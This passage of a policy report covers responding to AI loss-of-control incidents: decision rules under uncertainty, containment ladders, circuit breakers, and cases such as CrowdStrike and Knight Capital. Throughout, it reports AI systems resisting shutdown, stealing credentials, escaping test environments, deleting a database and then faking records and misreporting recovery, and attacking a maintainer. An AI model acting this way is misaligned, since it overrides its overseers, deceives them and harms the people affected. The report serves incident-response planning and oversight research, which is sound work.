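| Scheming | Covertly pursuing goals other than the intended ones while appearing to comply | An agent hides a forbidden shortcut so that people will accept its work |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Training on user ratings rewards a model for flattering people who like flattery |
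| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in people | Training has rewarded confident answers more than accurate ones |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | An agent keeps running in order to finish its task |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or data beyond authorised limits | An agent takes credentials that would help it pass a test |
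| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an objective that training taught wrongly | The wrong objective is itself a fault |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour during use | The gradual change is itself a fault |

So all seven could appear in a non-hostile system, and several did in the incidents of 2026. Scheming is probably the best evidence of hostility, because a system that hides its aims is at least working against the people who supervise it. Goal misgeneralisation and drift are hardly evidence of hostility.

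Experiments suggest that self-preserving behaviour is not strong evidence that a system is hostile. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that several models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a test where others had reported such resistance. The model was mistakenly trying to finish what it took to be its main goal, and it stopped resisting when the instructions said that complying with shutdown had priority. This explanation may not cover every model, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour in some models without eliminating it.

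IST also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, which could mislead a response team. One example is the coding system that deleted a production database. According to IST, it then created more than 4,000 fake user records to cover the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. IST finds signs of deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming in this case, so the incident meets three of the main criteria for Level 4, the second-highest level: at least three indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The only main criterion it doesn't meet is widespread incidents, yet IST calls the event isolated and quickly contained. The levels are more useful for tracking risk across the industry than for deciding whether one system is hostile.

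### How far an investigation can establish the cause

Suppose a company catches its coding agent putting a bug into the software that monitors it. The agent may be sabotaging its supervision, or it may be confused or have made a mistake. The company has to respond either way, but sabotage needs a very different fix from confusion or a mistake. The post *Why did my model do that?* uses this example to show how misleading apparent proof can be. The paper *Model Incrimination* argues that behaviour alone can't establish that a model is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those people intended. The paper's method begins by generating competing explanations for the behaviour.

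This kind of investigation can remain inconclusive even when the researchers control the whole environment. In the discussion of the post, one researcher wrote that all the evidence on OpenAI's o3 model was consistent with the model being confused about the user's wishes, but was "far from conclusive". The researcher also warned against relying on any single piece of evidence.

One reason for that caution is that the monitor may be wrong. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a forum post, describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 model appeared to be scheming because the scoring program counted an empty file as a covert violation. A response team that received this result as an alert, without the underlying files, might easily have taken it for proof of scheming.

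Tools that read a model's internal activity don't yet give a quick answer either. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of unexpected behaviour by changing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changed. Investigating agents that had these tools predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. This suggests that the most useful evidence in an emergency will often be an ordinary record of what the system did, and a controlled rerun if there is time.

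Experts may also read the same record differently. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for transcripts and screenshots of AI systems covertly pursuing unintended goals, or behaving in related ways. They counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. In a trial of the scoring, two expert reviewers rated 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The highest-scoring incident involved an agent that published a blog post shaming a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code, although the agent's instructions were not designed to produce such behaviour. The agent may still have been trying to get its code accepted, which would make this overreach, but it did so by attacking a person.

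Researchers also use "scheming" to mean different things. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that some studies count harmful behaviour that the experimenters instructed the model to produce. Others require the model to adopt the behaviour itself in pursuit of a goal, and others look for it when nothing in the prompt encourages it. A responder who hears that a model "has schemed before" should find out which of these happened, because a model that deceived when instructed to has given little evidence about how it behaves without that instruction.

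### A decision rule with invented numbers

Even after several hours of work, a team may have to choose a response with only a rough probability that a system is adversarial. Gruetzemacher recommends responding to accidents with circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, and to adversarial systems with escalating measures that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. But some interactions among AI systems resemble adversarial action even though no system intends it, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't yet cover how to tell the difference.

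A comparison of expected costs can help with the choice. It uses five quantities:

- p, the probability that the system is adversarial
- E, the cost of an escalating response
- R, the cost of a quick reset
- H, the extra harm if the escalating response hits a non-hostile system
- D, the extra loss if responders use a reset on an adversarial system

An escalating response costs E in any case, plus H if the system is non-hostile. Its expected cost is E + (1 − p)H. A reset costs R in any case, plus D if the system is adversarial, so its expected cost is R + pD. Escalation is cheaper on average when

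p > (E + H − R)/(D + H).

With the invented values E = 50, R = 2, H = 100 and D = 1,000, the threshold is 148/1,100, or about 13.5%. The units could be millions of dollars or any other measure of harm.

Now suppose the team initially thinks that 5% of incidents like this one involve an adversarial system, which is odds of 1 to 19. It then finds evidence, perhaps a falsified record, that is three times as likely to appear with an adversarial system as with a non-hostile one. The odds rise to 3 to 19, and the probability to 3/22, or about 13.6%. This is just above the level at which the team should escalate.

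A small change in either estimate would reverse this conclusion. If the evidence were 2.9 times as likely instead of three, the probability would be about 13.2%, and a reset would be better. If the team had started from 4% instead of 5%, a difference nobody can reliably detect, the same evidence would raise the probability only to about 11%.

A faulty monitor could matter even more. Suppose an alert appears for 60% of adversarial systems and 20% of others, making it three times as likely with an adversarial system. If a scoring error triggers the same alert in a further 20% of cases of both kinds, the rates become 80% and 40%. The alert is then only twice as likely with an adversarial system, and the probability that the system is adversarial falls from 13.6% to 9.5%. A second piece of evidence as strong as the original alert would raise 13.6% to 32%, but only if it were independent. Two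 alerts that depend on the same corrupted log provide little more evidence than one.

Near the threshold, the two choices have similar expected losses. At 13.6%, the expected loss is about 136 for escalating and 138 for resetting. At the original 5%, the figures are 145 and 52, so escalating would be a serious mistake. Even near the threshold, though, a reset could lead to a loss of 1,002, while the most that escalating could lose is 150. A team that particularly wants to avoid disaster therefore has a reason to escalate at a somewhat lower probability than the rule requires.

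The threshold depends heavily on D and H. The table keeps E at 50 and R at 2.

| | H = 0 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 200 | 24% | 49.3% | 87.3% |
| D = 1,000 | 4.8% | 13.5% | 52.4% |
| D = 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 9.5% |

Treating a system as hostile by default makes sense when the starting probability is already above the threshold. A starting probability of 5% is above it in three of the nine cases. One might be an agent that has reached the controls of a power grid, where a failed reset could allow lasting damage (D = 10,000, H = 100). Another might be an agent on an isolated test machine that nobody depends on, where a mistaken escalation would do no extra harm (D = 1,000, H = 0).

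Assuming hostility by default is wrong when many people depend on what the response would switch off. If H is 1,000 because an emergency shutdown would cut off hospitals, and D is also 1,000, the team needs to be more than 52% confident that the system is adversarial before responding as if it were. Starting from 5%, the team would need evidence about 21 times as likely to appear if the system is adversarial as if it is not. Few of IST's indicators could provide that on their own.

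Other purposes can justify the opposite default. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the AI model that scored their posts to assume ordinary error when in doubt. This was sensible because they were counting incidents. False positives would have inflated the count, and missing one real case put nobody in immediate danger.

Gruetzemacher suggests that the damage which justifies a containment measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure itself would do. The rule shows that this threshold should also depend on how likely the system is to be adversarial. If the team were certain that it was, escalation would be worthwhile once D exceeded E − R, which is 48 in the example. At a probability of 5%, with H at 100, D would have to exceed 2,860. A team that applied a proportional threshold without allowing for doubt would therefore escalate far too readily.

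Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national priority. That may well be a good reason to prepare. During an incident, though, whether a 5% probability is enough to justify a response depends on how much disruption the response would cause and whom it would hurt.

The rule compares only two responses, but in a real incident a team can often take a minor measure, watch what happens and then choose again. The rule also assumes that a reset works on any non-hostile system, but OpenAI's agents soon got around the rebuild of July 2026. For choosing a response, p should therefore be the probability that the system will work around a reset, whatever its motive. This probability is also easier to estimate than motive.

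### Acting on behaviour and lost authority

Responders may do better to leave intent aside at first. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence systems, proposes that accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain serious actions outside a system's authorised scope, and do so in the time available. If they can't, control has failed for that operation, and nobody needs to prove that the system meant to defy them. This failure of "operational control" is a much lower bar than loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term.

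The article describes a hypothetical military logistics system. An operator discovers bad data and withdraws the system's permission to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the withdrawal, but a software agent to which the system had delegated work keeps making changes through another service. The operator doesn't know whether this is a fault or resistance, and doesn't need to know before cutting off the agent's access.

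Eurasia Review distinguishes three states of evidence. If records show that the system exceeded its authority, there has been a boundary violation. If they show that people couldn't contain the activity in time, operational control has failed. If records are missing or unreliable, control is unverified, and the organisation should have to justify letting the system continue. If it can't, it should reduce the system's permissions and switch the system to a safer mode that it has already tested. The records should come from systems that the AI can't alter.

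This position seems right for immediate containment. Revoking an agent's credentials or disconnecting its machine usually causes little disruption and helps whether the cause is a thief, a hostile system or a faulty program. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run on 27 June on this basis. RAND's participants reasoned similarly when they looked for no-regret measures.

But the position works less well as containment becomes more disruptive. Participants in the RAND exercise listed isolating a compromised data centre as a no-regret measure, and it would be one if the data centre held only test runs. If it also held a hospital's patient records, officials might seriously regret isolating it. In that case, they would have to estimate how likely the system was to work around a milder measure, and the decision rule would apply again.

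Classifying an incident also depends on someone having clearly defined the system's authority. An instruction to break into a computer does little to limit the system unless it specifies which computer. If trading agents drain a market while each stays within its authority, responders need to be able to act on the harm alone.

Three later decisions can't be made on behaviour alone.

A government can disconnect an agent without knowing who sent it, but it needs to know that before it can justly punish a state. The RAND participants' plan to confront China would have required proof that China was responsible. When a government is considering retaliating, whether the incident was an attack or an accident could decide whether there is a war.

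**Neutralisation.** To remove the cause of an incident, responders have to know what it was. If a model misunderstood its instructions, correcting them may be enough, whereas a model that deliberately sabotages its supervision needs a much more thorough response. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes an accident, which may end when a single coordination mechanism is switched off, from a contained adversarial system, which may resist removal. Responders would have to look for such a system even after it appeared to have stopped.

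A system may stop misbehaving only because it has lost the opportunity. Eurasia Review points out that restarting a process doesn't show that anyone has understood or contained the problem, so a team needs separate evidence of that before it restores the system's authority. OpenAI lacked such evidence when it resumed cyber testing on 7 July.

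## Where a response designed for an enemy goes wrong

Plans for fighting an enemy assume that threats will change the opponent's choices, that responders should cut contact and keep what they know secret, that they can destroy the opponent's equipment without loss to themselves, and that every measure should stay until they have proved the enemy gone. Each assumption can fail when the cause of an emergency is an AI system without hostile intent, but the evidence is stronger for some of these failures than for others. Ordinary computer outages show the harm done by losing shared equipment, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows some of the problems with cutting contact. The failure of threats and the harm from keeping measures too long are mostly inferred. Responders are not known to have made any of the 2026 AI incidents worse by treating a system as an enemy.

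### Threats with nothing to act on

A threat works by changing what an opponent expects to gain or lose. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment could deter an AI system from a bid for control by making it less sure of succeeding, but accepts that this applies only to adversarial incidents. If trading agents drain a market while each follows its instructions, none of them has chosen that outcome, so a threat could not deter them from it.

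An overreaching agent makes choices, but threatening it may make those choices worse. The nearest real evidence comes from OpenAI's agents, which believed they faced a check for cheating. On METR's reading, many of them went into Hugging Face to investigate that check. The prospect of a penalty redirected them but didn't stop them. That penalty was only a failing mark, so the case is weak evidence about graver threats. Still, some models in laboratory tests worked around a shutdown that would have interrupted their task, and warning such a system of a shutdown might give it time to prepare.

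Threats can still be useful against people. Smith and colleagues report that participants in RAND's exercise wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis, which would make sense whatever the AI system's goals were. Threatening a developer with fines may make it more careful before an incident, but once one has begun, engineers who expect prosecution may want a lawyer's approval before they share anything. No published case shows this happening in an AI incident. A government loses little by postponing decisions about penalties until the system has stopped, and doing so can reduce the risk.

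### Cutting contact and keeping secrets

Armies keep information from an enemy because the enemy will use it. In an AI incident, the people who know most about the system usually work for its developer. They can read its instructions and records and can often switch it off. RAND's participants noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information about what the system was doing.

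Hugging Face had to manage without the developer because it didn't know who the developer was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gives two possible explanations. The attacker might be using a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Neither suggested that the intruder was part of a company's own test, which that company could end.

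The investigators first tried to analyse the records of the attack with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. The company advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

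Responders do have good reasons for secrecy, however, because a system inside a network may be able to read what its defenders write to one another. OpenAI's agents read the access keys for security tools before the company stopped them, and participants in one RAND run expected that a rogue agent would have compromised ordinary telecommunications. Hugging Face also kept all the credentials in its records inside the company by doing the analysis in-house. Responders can still talk to the developer if they change how they do it, for example by telephoning its engineers or using computers that the system has never reached.

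Hugging Face also chose to publish before it knew who was responsible. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had already begun containment and forensic work by the time the two companies' teams made contact. OpenAI might have asked about the credentials among its agents' files anyway, but the public notice must have made the connection easier to see.

### Destroying equipment that other people use

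An army can destroy an enemy's radar without losing anything of its own, but an AI system usually runs on computers that other people need. RAND's participants expected their emergency actions to have serious effects on society and the economy, but could not estimate those effects and asked for more analysis. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting off power could affect life-support equipment, and that losing digital infrastructure for days could severely disrupt supply chains.

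This problem doesn't depend on motive, since a hostile AI system would also run on shared equipment. But with a non-hostile system, a milder measure is more likely to have been enough. Gruetzemacher accepts catastrophic damage to infrastructure only as a last resort, to prevent something worse. That is a reasonable defence of extreme measures against a system that nothing else can stop, but it doesn't justify them when an engineer could have ended a test run.

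Withdrawing a model from all its users would be less violent but could still do harm. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that work built around a model could be disrupted overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both men sell security products, and neither measures the harm.

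Destruction also removes evidence, because nobody can rerun a deleted model to find out why it misbehaved, and switching off a computer erases its working memory. RAND's participants wanted to capture copies of the AI system for study. OpenAI kept the research model from the July attack, but deactivated it, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it.

A plan that starts with cutting the power is a poor one even against a real attacker, because it can destroy evidence that careful responders would preserve. In December 2020, after attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network management program, CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* required US federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions. Agencies with the necessary expertise had to copy the machines' memory first.

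### Waiting for proof that the enemy has gone

Gruetzemacher's rule is to keep each escalating measure in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. This makes sense against an adversary that might only be hiding. But if a fault caused the emergency, there is no adversary to find, and whatever responders switched off stays off until they decide they have searched hard enough.

The SolarWinds response shows how long such caution can last. CISA ordered agencies to wait for its instructions before rebuilding their machines and reinstalling the software, MSSP Alert reported. More than three weeks after the order, CISA (2021) said agencies without signs of further intrusion could rebuild or upgrade if they accepted the risk of running Orion. They had to use a version at least as recent as one that the National Security Agency (NSA) had examined and found free of the known malicious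 code. Even then, CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* advised some organisations to keep watching for further activity by the attackers. This caution was reasonable because intruders had been inside the networks, but the same wait after a fault would mostly prolong the outage.

Dropping the requirement for proof would be worse, as OpenAI showed when it returned to cyber testing early in July 2026 and its agents got out again, even though they were not hostile. The proof required should depend on the cause of the incident. After a faulty update, engineers can install the corrected version on a few machines and check that they run. After overreach, they need evidence that the agent no longer has both a reason and a way to do the same thing again. This is harder to get, but it doesn't require proving that the agent isn't hiding hostile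 intent.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

One of the best-documented examples of sudden, widespread damage without hostile intent came from a software update, not an AI agent. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file of detection settings for Falcon, its security software, which runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the program that checks such files let this one through even though it contained bad data. When Falcon loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows.

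| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the update | — |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws it | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| 19 July, 15:30 | CISA issues its first alert, which rules out malicious activity | 11 hours |
| 21 July, 13:45 | CISA reports that Microsoft has released a repair tool | 2 days 10 hours |
| 25 July, 00:00 | More than 97% of Falcon's Windows sensors are online | 5 days 20 hours |
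| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% are online | 10 days 20 hours |
| 6 August | CrowdStrike publishes its full analysis of the cause | 18 days |

CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) cites Microsoft's estimate that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. That was enough to disrupt airlines, banks and hospitals and cancel thousands of flights, according to *CrowdStrike Outage*, a summary from CHDS, a US centre for homeland security studies.

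The withdrawal protected every computer that came online afterwards, but TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next* points out that it came too late for many customers, whose machines had already crashed. Microsoft's tool started an affected computer from a USB drive, so somebody had to go to the machine. The recovery percentages in CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) compare the number of Falcon's Windows sensors online with the number the week before. They include machines that never crashed, so they don't show what share of the damaged machines was working. But the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% was close to normal.

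If the US government had treated the CrowdStrike failure as an attack through a trusted supplier and copied the SolarWinds order, customers would have had to disconnect or power down Falcon everywhere. This would have included computers that were working normally because they had been off during the 78 minutes when the faulty update was available. Customers could have kept those computers off or run them without their security software on a day when criminals were already exploiting the outage. They would also have had to refuse CrowdStrike's correction until someone independent had checked it. If that had taken three weeks, they would have waited until 9 August, ten days after nearly all the Falcon sensors were back online.

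Declaring the 2024 CrowdStrike failure an attack would also have changed who was in charge. After the SolarWinds attack, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a joint group to coordinate the response, according to CISA. In 2024, CISA instead worked closely with CrowdStrike and relayed its instructions. Calling the failure an attack might have helped scammers. CrowdStrike (2024) received reports of people who posed as independent researchers, claimed to have evidence of a cyberattack and offered advice on repairs. Official confirmation would have made their story more believable.

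All this is counterfactual. CISA's statement that there was no malicious activity also relied on confirmation from CrowdStrike, and a supplier can be honestly wrong about its own product. Here, though, CrowdStrike could identify the bad file, and computers that started up after the file was withdrawn did not crash. An AI agent may provide no such clear test. Unlike a settings file, which does nothing once removed, an agent may look for another route, so the comparison fits faults and cascades much better than overreach.

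Engineers sometimes mistake a fault for an attack. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, began failing across its network. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to a database made it produce an oversized file for the system that detects bots. The database made a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on separate equipment, also went down by coincidence, and this led some of the staff to think an attacker was targeting both. They had good reason to worry, since Cloudflare had recently blocked some of the largest attacks ever recorded, as SC Media noted.

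Staff stopped the bad files at 14:24 UTC, about three hours after the failures began, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. Prince describes the mistaken suspicion of an attack but doesn't say how much of the delay it caused. At 13:05, before it turned to restoring an older file, the team reduced the damage by routing two services around the failing part of the network, a step that didn't depend on who or what was responsible.

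Both faulty files were part of a defence against enemies. CrowdStrike released its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but sent detection settings to everyone quickly to keep up with new threats. Cloudflare distributed its file across its whole network every few minutes for the same reason. CrowdStrike has since promised to release such settings gradually, starting with a small group of machines. Anyone designing an emergency command to stop AI agents everywhere at once should expect similar accidents and try the command on a few machines first whenever there is time.

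### The case for assuming hostility

These drawbacks have to be weighed against the danger of trusting a system that is hostile. Responders can't verify a motive during an incident. When Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, it could see stolen credentials and copied source code. The judgement that the agents had been mapping out what they could do, fairly cautiously, became public only in late July, in an analysis of the records that Fortune reported. Treating the intruder as a thief was sensible, and would have been even if someone had suggested a runaway test.

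If responders are known to treat accidents leniently, a hostile system would also have a strong reason to make its actions look accidental. Human attackers already exploit trust in things that appear harmless. The SolarWinds attackers, for example, hid their code in routine updates from a reputable company. Good behaviour after containment would not prove that a system was harmless either, since a patient adversary would behave well until people relaxed.

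The two mistakes also differ in how far people can recover from them. Almost all of CrowdStrike's customers were back online within eleven days of a very bad outage. If people wrongly trusted a highly capable adversarial system, they might never regain control. Even a low probability of hostility can therefore justify a severe response, depending on the losses on each side.

The AI incidents of 2026 support this position more than they support its critics. Axios reported that OpenAI missed or did not act on warnings. A team that assumed hostility would probably have acted on them and stopped the run on 27 June. There is no comparable AI case in which a team did harm by being too suspicious.

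So assuming hostility by default seems right for early measures that people can easily reverse, and for the decision to restart. It is much less convincing for destructive measures, because those can also do irreversible harm. A patient could die when a hospital loses power, for example, and the system might turn out not to have been hostile. The assumption also need not extend to the people who built the system. After the SolarWinds attack, agencies that wanted to keep using the company's Orion software got the replacement from SolarWinds itself, after the NSA had checked it. Responders could likewise act on an AI developer's advice while checking what it tells them against records that neither the developer nor the system controls.

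### Measures that serve both kinds of incident

Hugging Face's response is the best example of measures that work whatever the motive. While it still believed it faced an attacker, it closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and others as a precaution, and brought in outside investigators. These measures were still appropriate after OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, since the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend.

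| Measure | If the system is hostile | If it is overreaching or faulty | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Takes away stolen access | Takes away access the agent needs to continue | Legitimate services that share the credentials stop |
| Isolate machines | Limits its spread | Keeps an agent out of other systems, or breaks a cascade | Users lose the service, and remote repair may become impossible |
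| Copy records to a separate place | Helps to establish who is responsible | Helps engineers to find the fault | Copying may delay isolation |
| Restore an earlier version | Removes planted code | Removes the faulty file or setting | The earlier version may have the same weakness |
| Reach the developer by a separate channel | Brings in people who know the system | Brings in people who can probably stop it | The developer may be wrong about its own system |

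Isolation is the measure most likely to cause harm of its own, so responders need to know beforehand which machines people depend on.

Many organisations may also be unable to carry out even the simplest of these steps. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so the figure deserves some caution.

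## Containing an incident in stages

After cutting off a misbehaving agent, responders still need to know who may order something more drastic if that fails, and when to reconnect the agent. In Gruetzemacher's framework, both depend on the type of incident. It uses circuit breakers for accidental loss of control and an escalation ladder for adversarial loss of control. The circuit breakers are the more convincing half because other industries have long experience with them. The framework handles overreach less well, and overreach caused most of the known incidents of 2026.

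### Circuit breakers and escalation ladders

A circuit breaker is a measure prepared in advance that triggers automatically at a set threshold and that people can reset quickly. It is meant to slow or separate systems that act too fast or depend too closely on one another, so that engineers can investigate and restore service.

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe measures, each approved by a higher authority than the last and kept in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where states climb the ladder partly to show resolve to an opponent. With an AI system, the ladder is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate and ensure that someone senior enough has approved it.

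Both kinds of measure target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power that an AI system needs to operate. Gruetzemacher sorts them into three classes.

| Class | When it applies | Escalation ladder | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The incident doesn't justify significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against the rogue one | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve an action |
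| 1 | It justifies significant restrictions | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
| 2 | It justifies a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

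Class 0 is limited to disrupting a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump after that, because an incident that spreads beyond one data centre probably involves many agents or copies of a system.

The two columns contain many similar measures. In Class 0 both isolate particular systems, and in Class 1 both divide networks and restrict computing power. They differ mainly in who starts a measure and what must happen before anyone ends it. Some entries in the last column, such as a shutdown that a regulator has to order, are not automatic and so don't meet the definition of a circuit breaker. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would do so much damage. He would allow them only in extreme cases, such as an incident that had left people unable to carry out containment themselves.

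He adds two matrices to help planners match measures to incidents. Both include how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure, and the one for adversarial incidents combines this with the system's strategic capability.

| | AI not deeply embedded | AI deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | "Self-exfiltration window": a system has just begun to operate independently but still depends on identifiable computers | "Rogue AI": a sophisticated system seeks power and actively resists control |
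| **Low capability** | "Nuisance rogue": a system resists shutdown but is too weak, or has too little access, to be hard to contain | "ARA swarm": many modest agents copy themselves across cloud services and consumer devices |

The matrix for accidents replaces capability with the speed of events and how tightly the systems are coupled.

| | AI not deeply embedded | AI deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
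| **High speed and coupling** | "Cascade event": a failure spreads among AI systems faster than people can supervise them | "Emergent autonomous dynamics": systems in several sectors reinforce one another's behaviour in ways that look adversarial, though none intends it |
| **Low speed and coupling** | "Sub-LOC": oversight has weakened, but people can easily regain full control | "Slow capture": over years, people come to depend on AI and lose the skills to do without it |

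Circuit breakers are not suited to slow capture, because it has no sudden peak to trigger them. Switching the systems off for an hour also would not restore skills that people had lost over a decade.

Gruetzemacher also requires circuit breakers to fail safe, so that a compromised breaker leaves the system disconnected. This can conflict with his principle that the threshold for a measure should match the damage the measure would do, because a broken sensor could trigger a disconnection when there had been no incident. That would hardly matter on a test machine but could be a disaster on a national network. Disconnection therefore seems a good default only where it would do little harm. For anything larger, the default should cut the AI system's own connections and keep the services people depend on running.

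### How the US stock market stops

Gruetzemacher models circuit breakers on nuclear reactors, electrical grids and stock markets. An emergency reactor shutdown, or scram, stops the chain reaction when a reading leaves the safe range, but operators must keep cooling the fuel afterwards. On a grid, equipment disconnects automatically when the current's frequency strays too far from normal, which protects the rest of the network.

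The stock market's version is the easiest to compare with AI agents, because much of the trading is automated and no single firm controls it. The New York Stock Exchange's current rule is 7.12, and other exchanges have matching ones. Gruetzemacher calls the rule "SEC Rule 80B", after the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, but Rule 80B belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, and SEC (2020) describes it as no longer operative. A filing by one of the other exchanges, Cboe EDGX (2026), keeps the existing terms, which depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

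- A fall of 7% stops trading in all stocks for 15 minutes.
- A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day.

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m. They apply regardless of what caused the fall, and trading resumes after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has explained it.

The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) describes several attempts to set the thresholds. The 1988 rules, adopted after the previous year's crash, required a trading halt when the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points, then about 12%. By 1996, share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. Exchanges raised the figure to 350 points, but when a fall of that size first stopped trading, in October 1997, it was again only about 4.5%, and the industry thought the halt unjustified.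 The exchanges then changed to percentages, beginning at 10%. That proved too high in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the market dropped 9% and rebounded without a halt. The present levels date from 2012. A limit on the total number of connections that a company's agents may make would likewise go out of date as the company added agents.

The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. Each time, staff from the exchanges and regulators were already on a shared call when trading stopped, and stayed on it until trading had fully resumed. Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped promptly. About 5,000 options trades still went through after the halts began and were later cancelled. People often can't cancel an AI agent's actions in the same way, for example when it has already read a stolen file.

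The SEC concluded that the halts had worked as designed and done no apparent harm, but that the evidence they had calmed the market was inconclusive. Three of the four came at or near the start of the day, when prices usually swing most, so trading might have settled anyway. The March halts are therefore good evidence that an automatic stop can work across many organisations at once, but much weaker evidence that a pause removes the cause of the trouble.

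A circuit breaker also protects only against the conditions it covers. The market-wide halts apply during the ordinary trading day, and US exchanges have been preparing to trade overnight. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets different protections for individual stocks at night, expected to start on 6 December. Exchanges must prevent trades outside a price band, usually 20% either side of recent prices, but trading does not automatically pause when the price reaches the edge of the band. Instead, the exchange that lists the stock must decide whether to halt it. The exchanges will collect data on overnight trading before they propose a permanent design. This approach is also sensible for AI agents when nobody yet knows what normal activity looks like.

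### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Market-wide halts did not help Knight Capital, a large US brokerage, when one of its own programs failed on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case.

A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The eighth still had old code, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled and so kept sending more. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, which lost Knight over $460 million.

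Knight received warnings but had no working way to stop the orders. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. When trading began, senior staff saw an unusually large holding build up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Elsewhere in the company, some trading strategies shut down automatically when they passed set limits.

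Knight's staff looked for the fault while the program was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to fail in the same way. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They could have disconnected it without first finding the fault.

The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If it had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have saved roughly $409 million. This estimate is rough because the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares.

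Knight's case also suggests a correction to Gruetzemacher's matching principle. He would allow a severe measure once the damage from an incident has passed a threshold, which implies waiting for damage to accumulate. But five minutes into Knight's failure, most of the damage was still to come. Responders can't recover what has already been lost, so they should compare the harm a measure would do with the further damage it is likely to prevent. In a fast incident, waiting for the threshold can allow most of the loss to happen.

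### A circuit breaker for a group of agents

Suppose a company uses 200 AI agents to order medical supplies for hospitals. One morning a supplier changes its website, and the agents stop receiving order confirmations. They try again, and each failed attempt leads to several more. The numbers in this example are invented.

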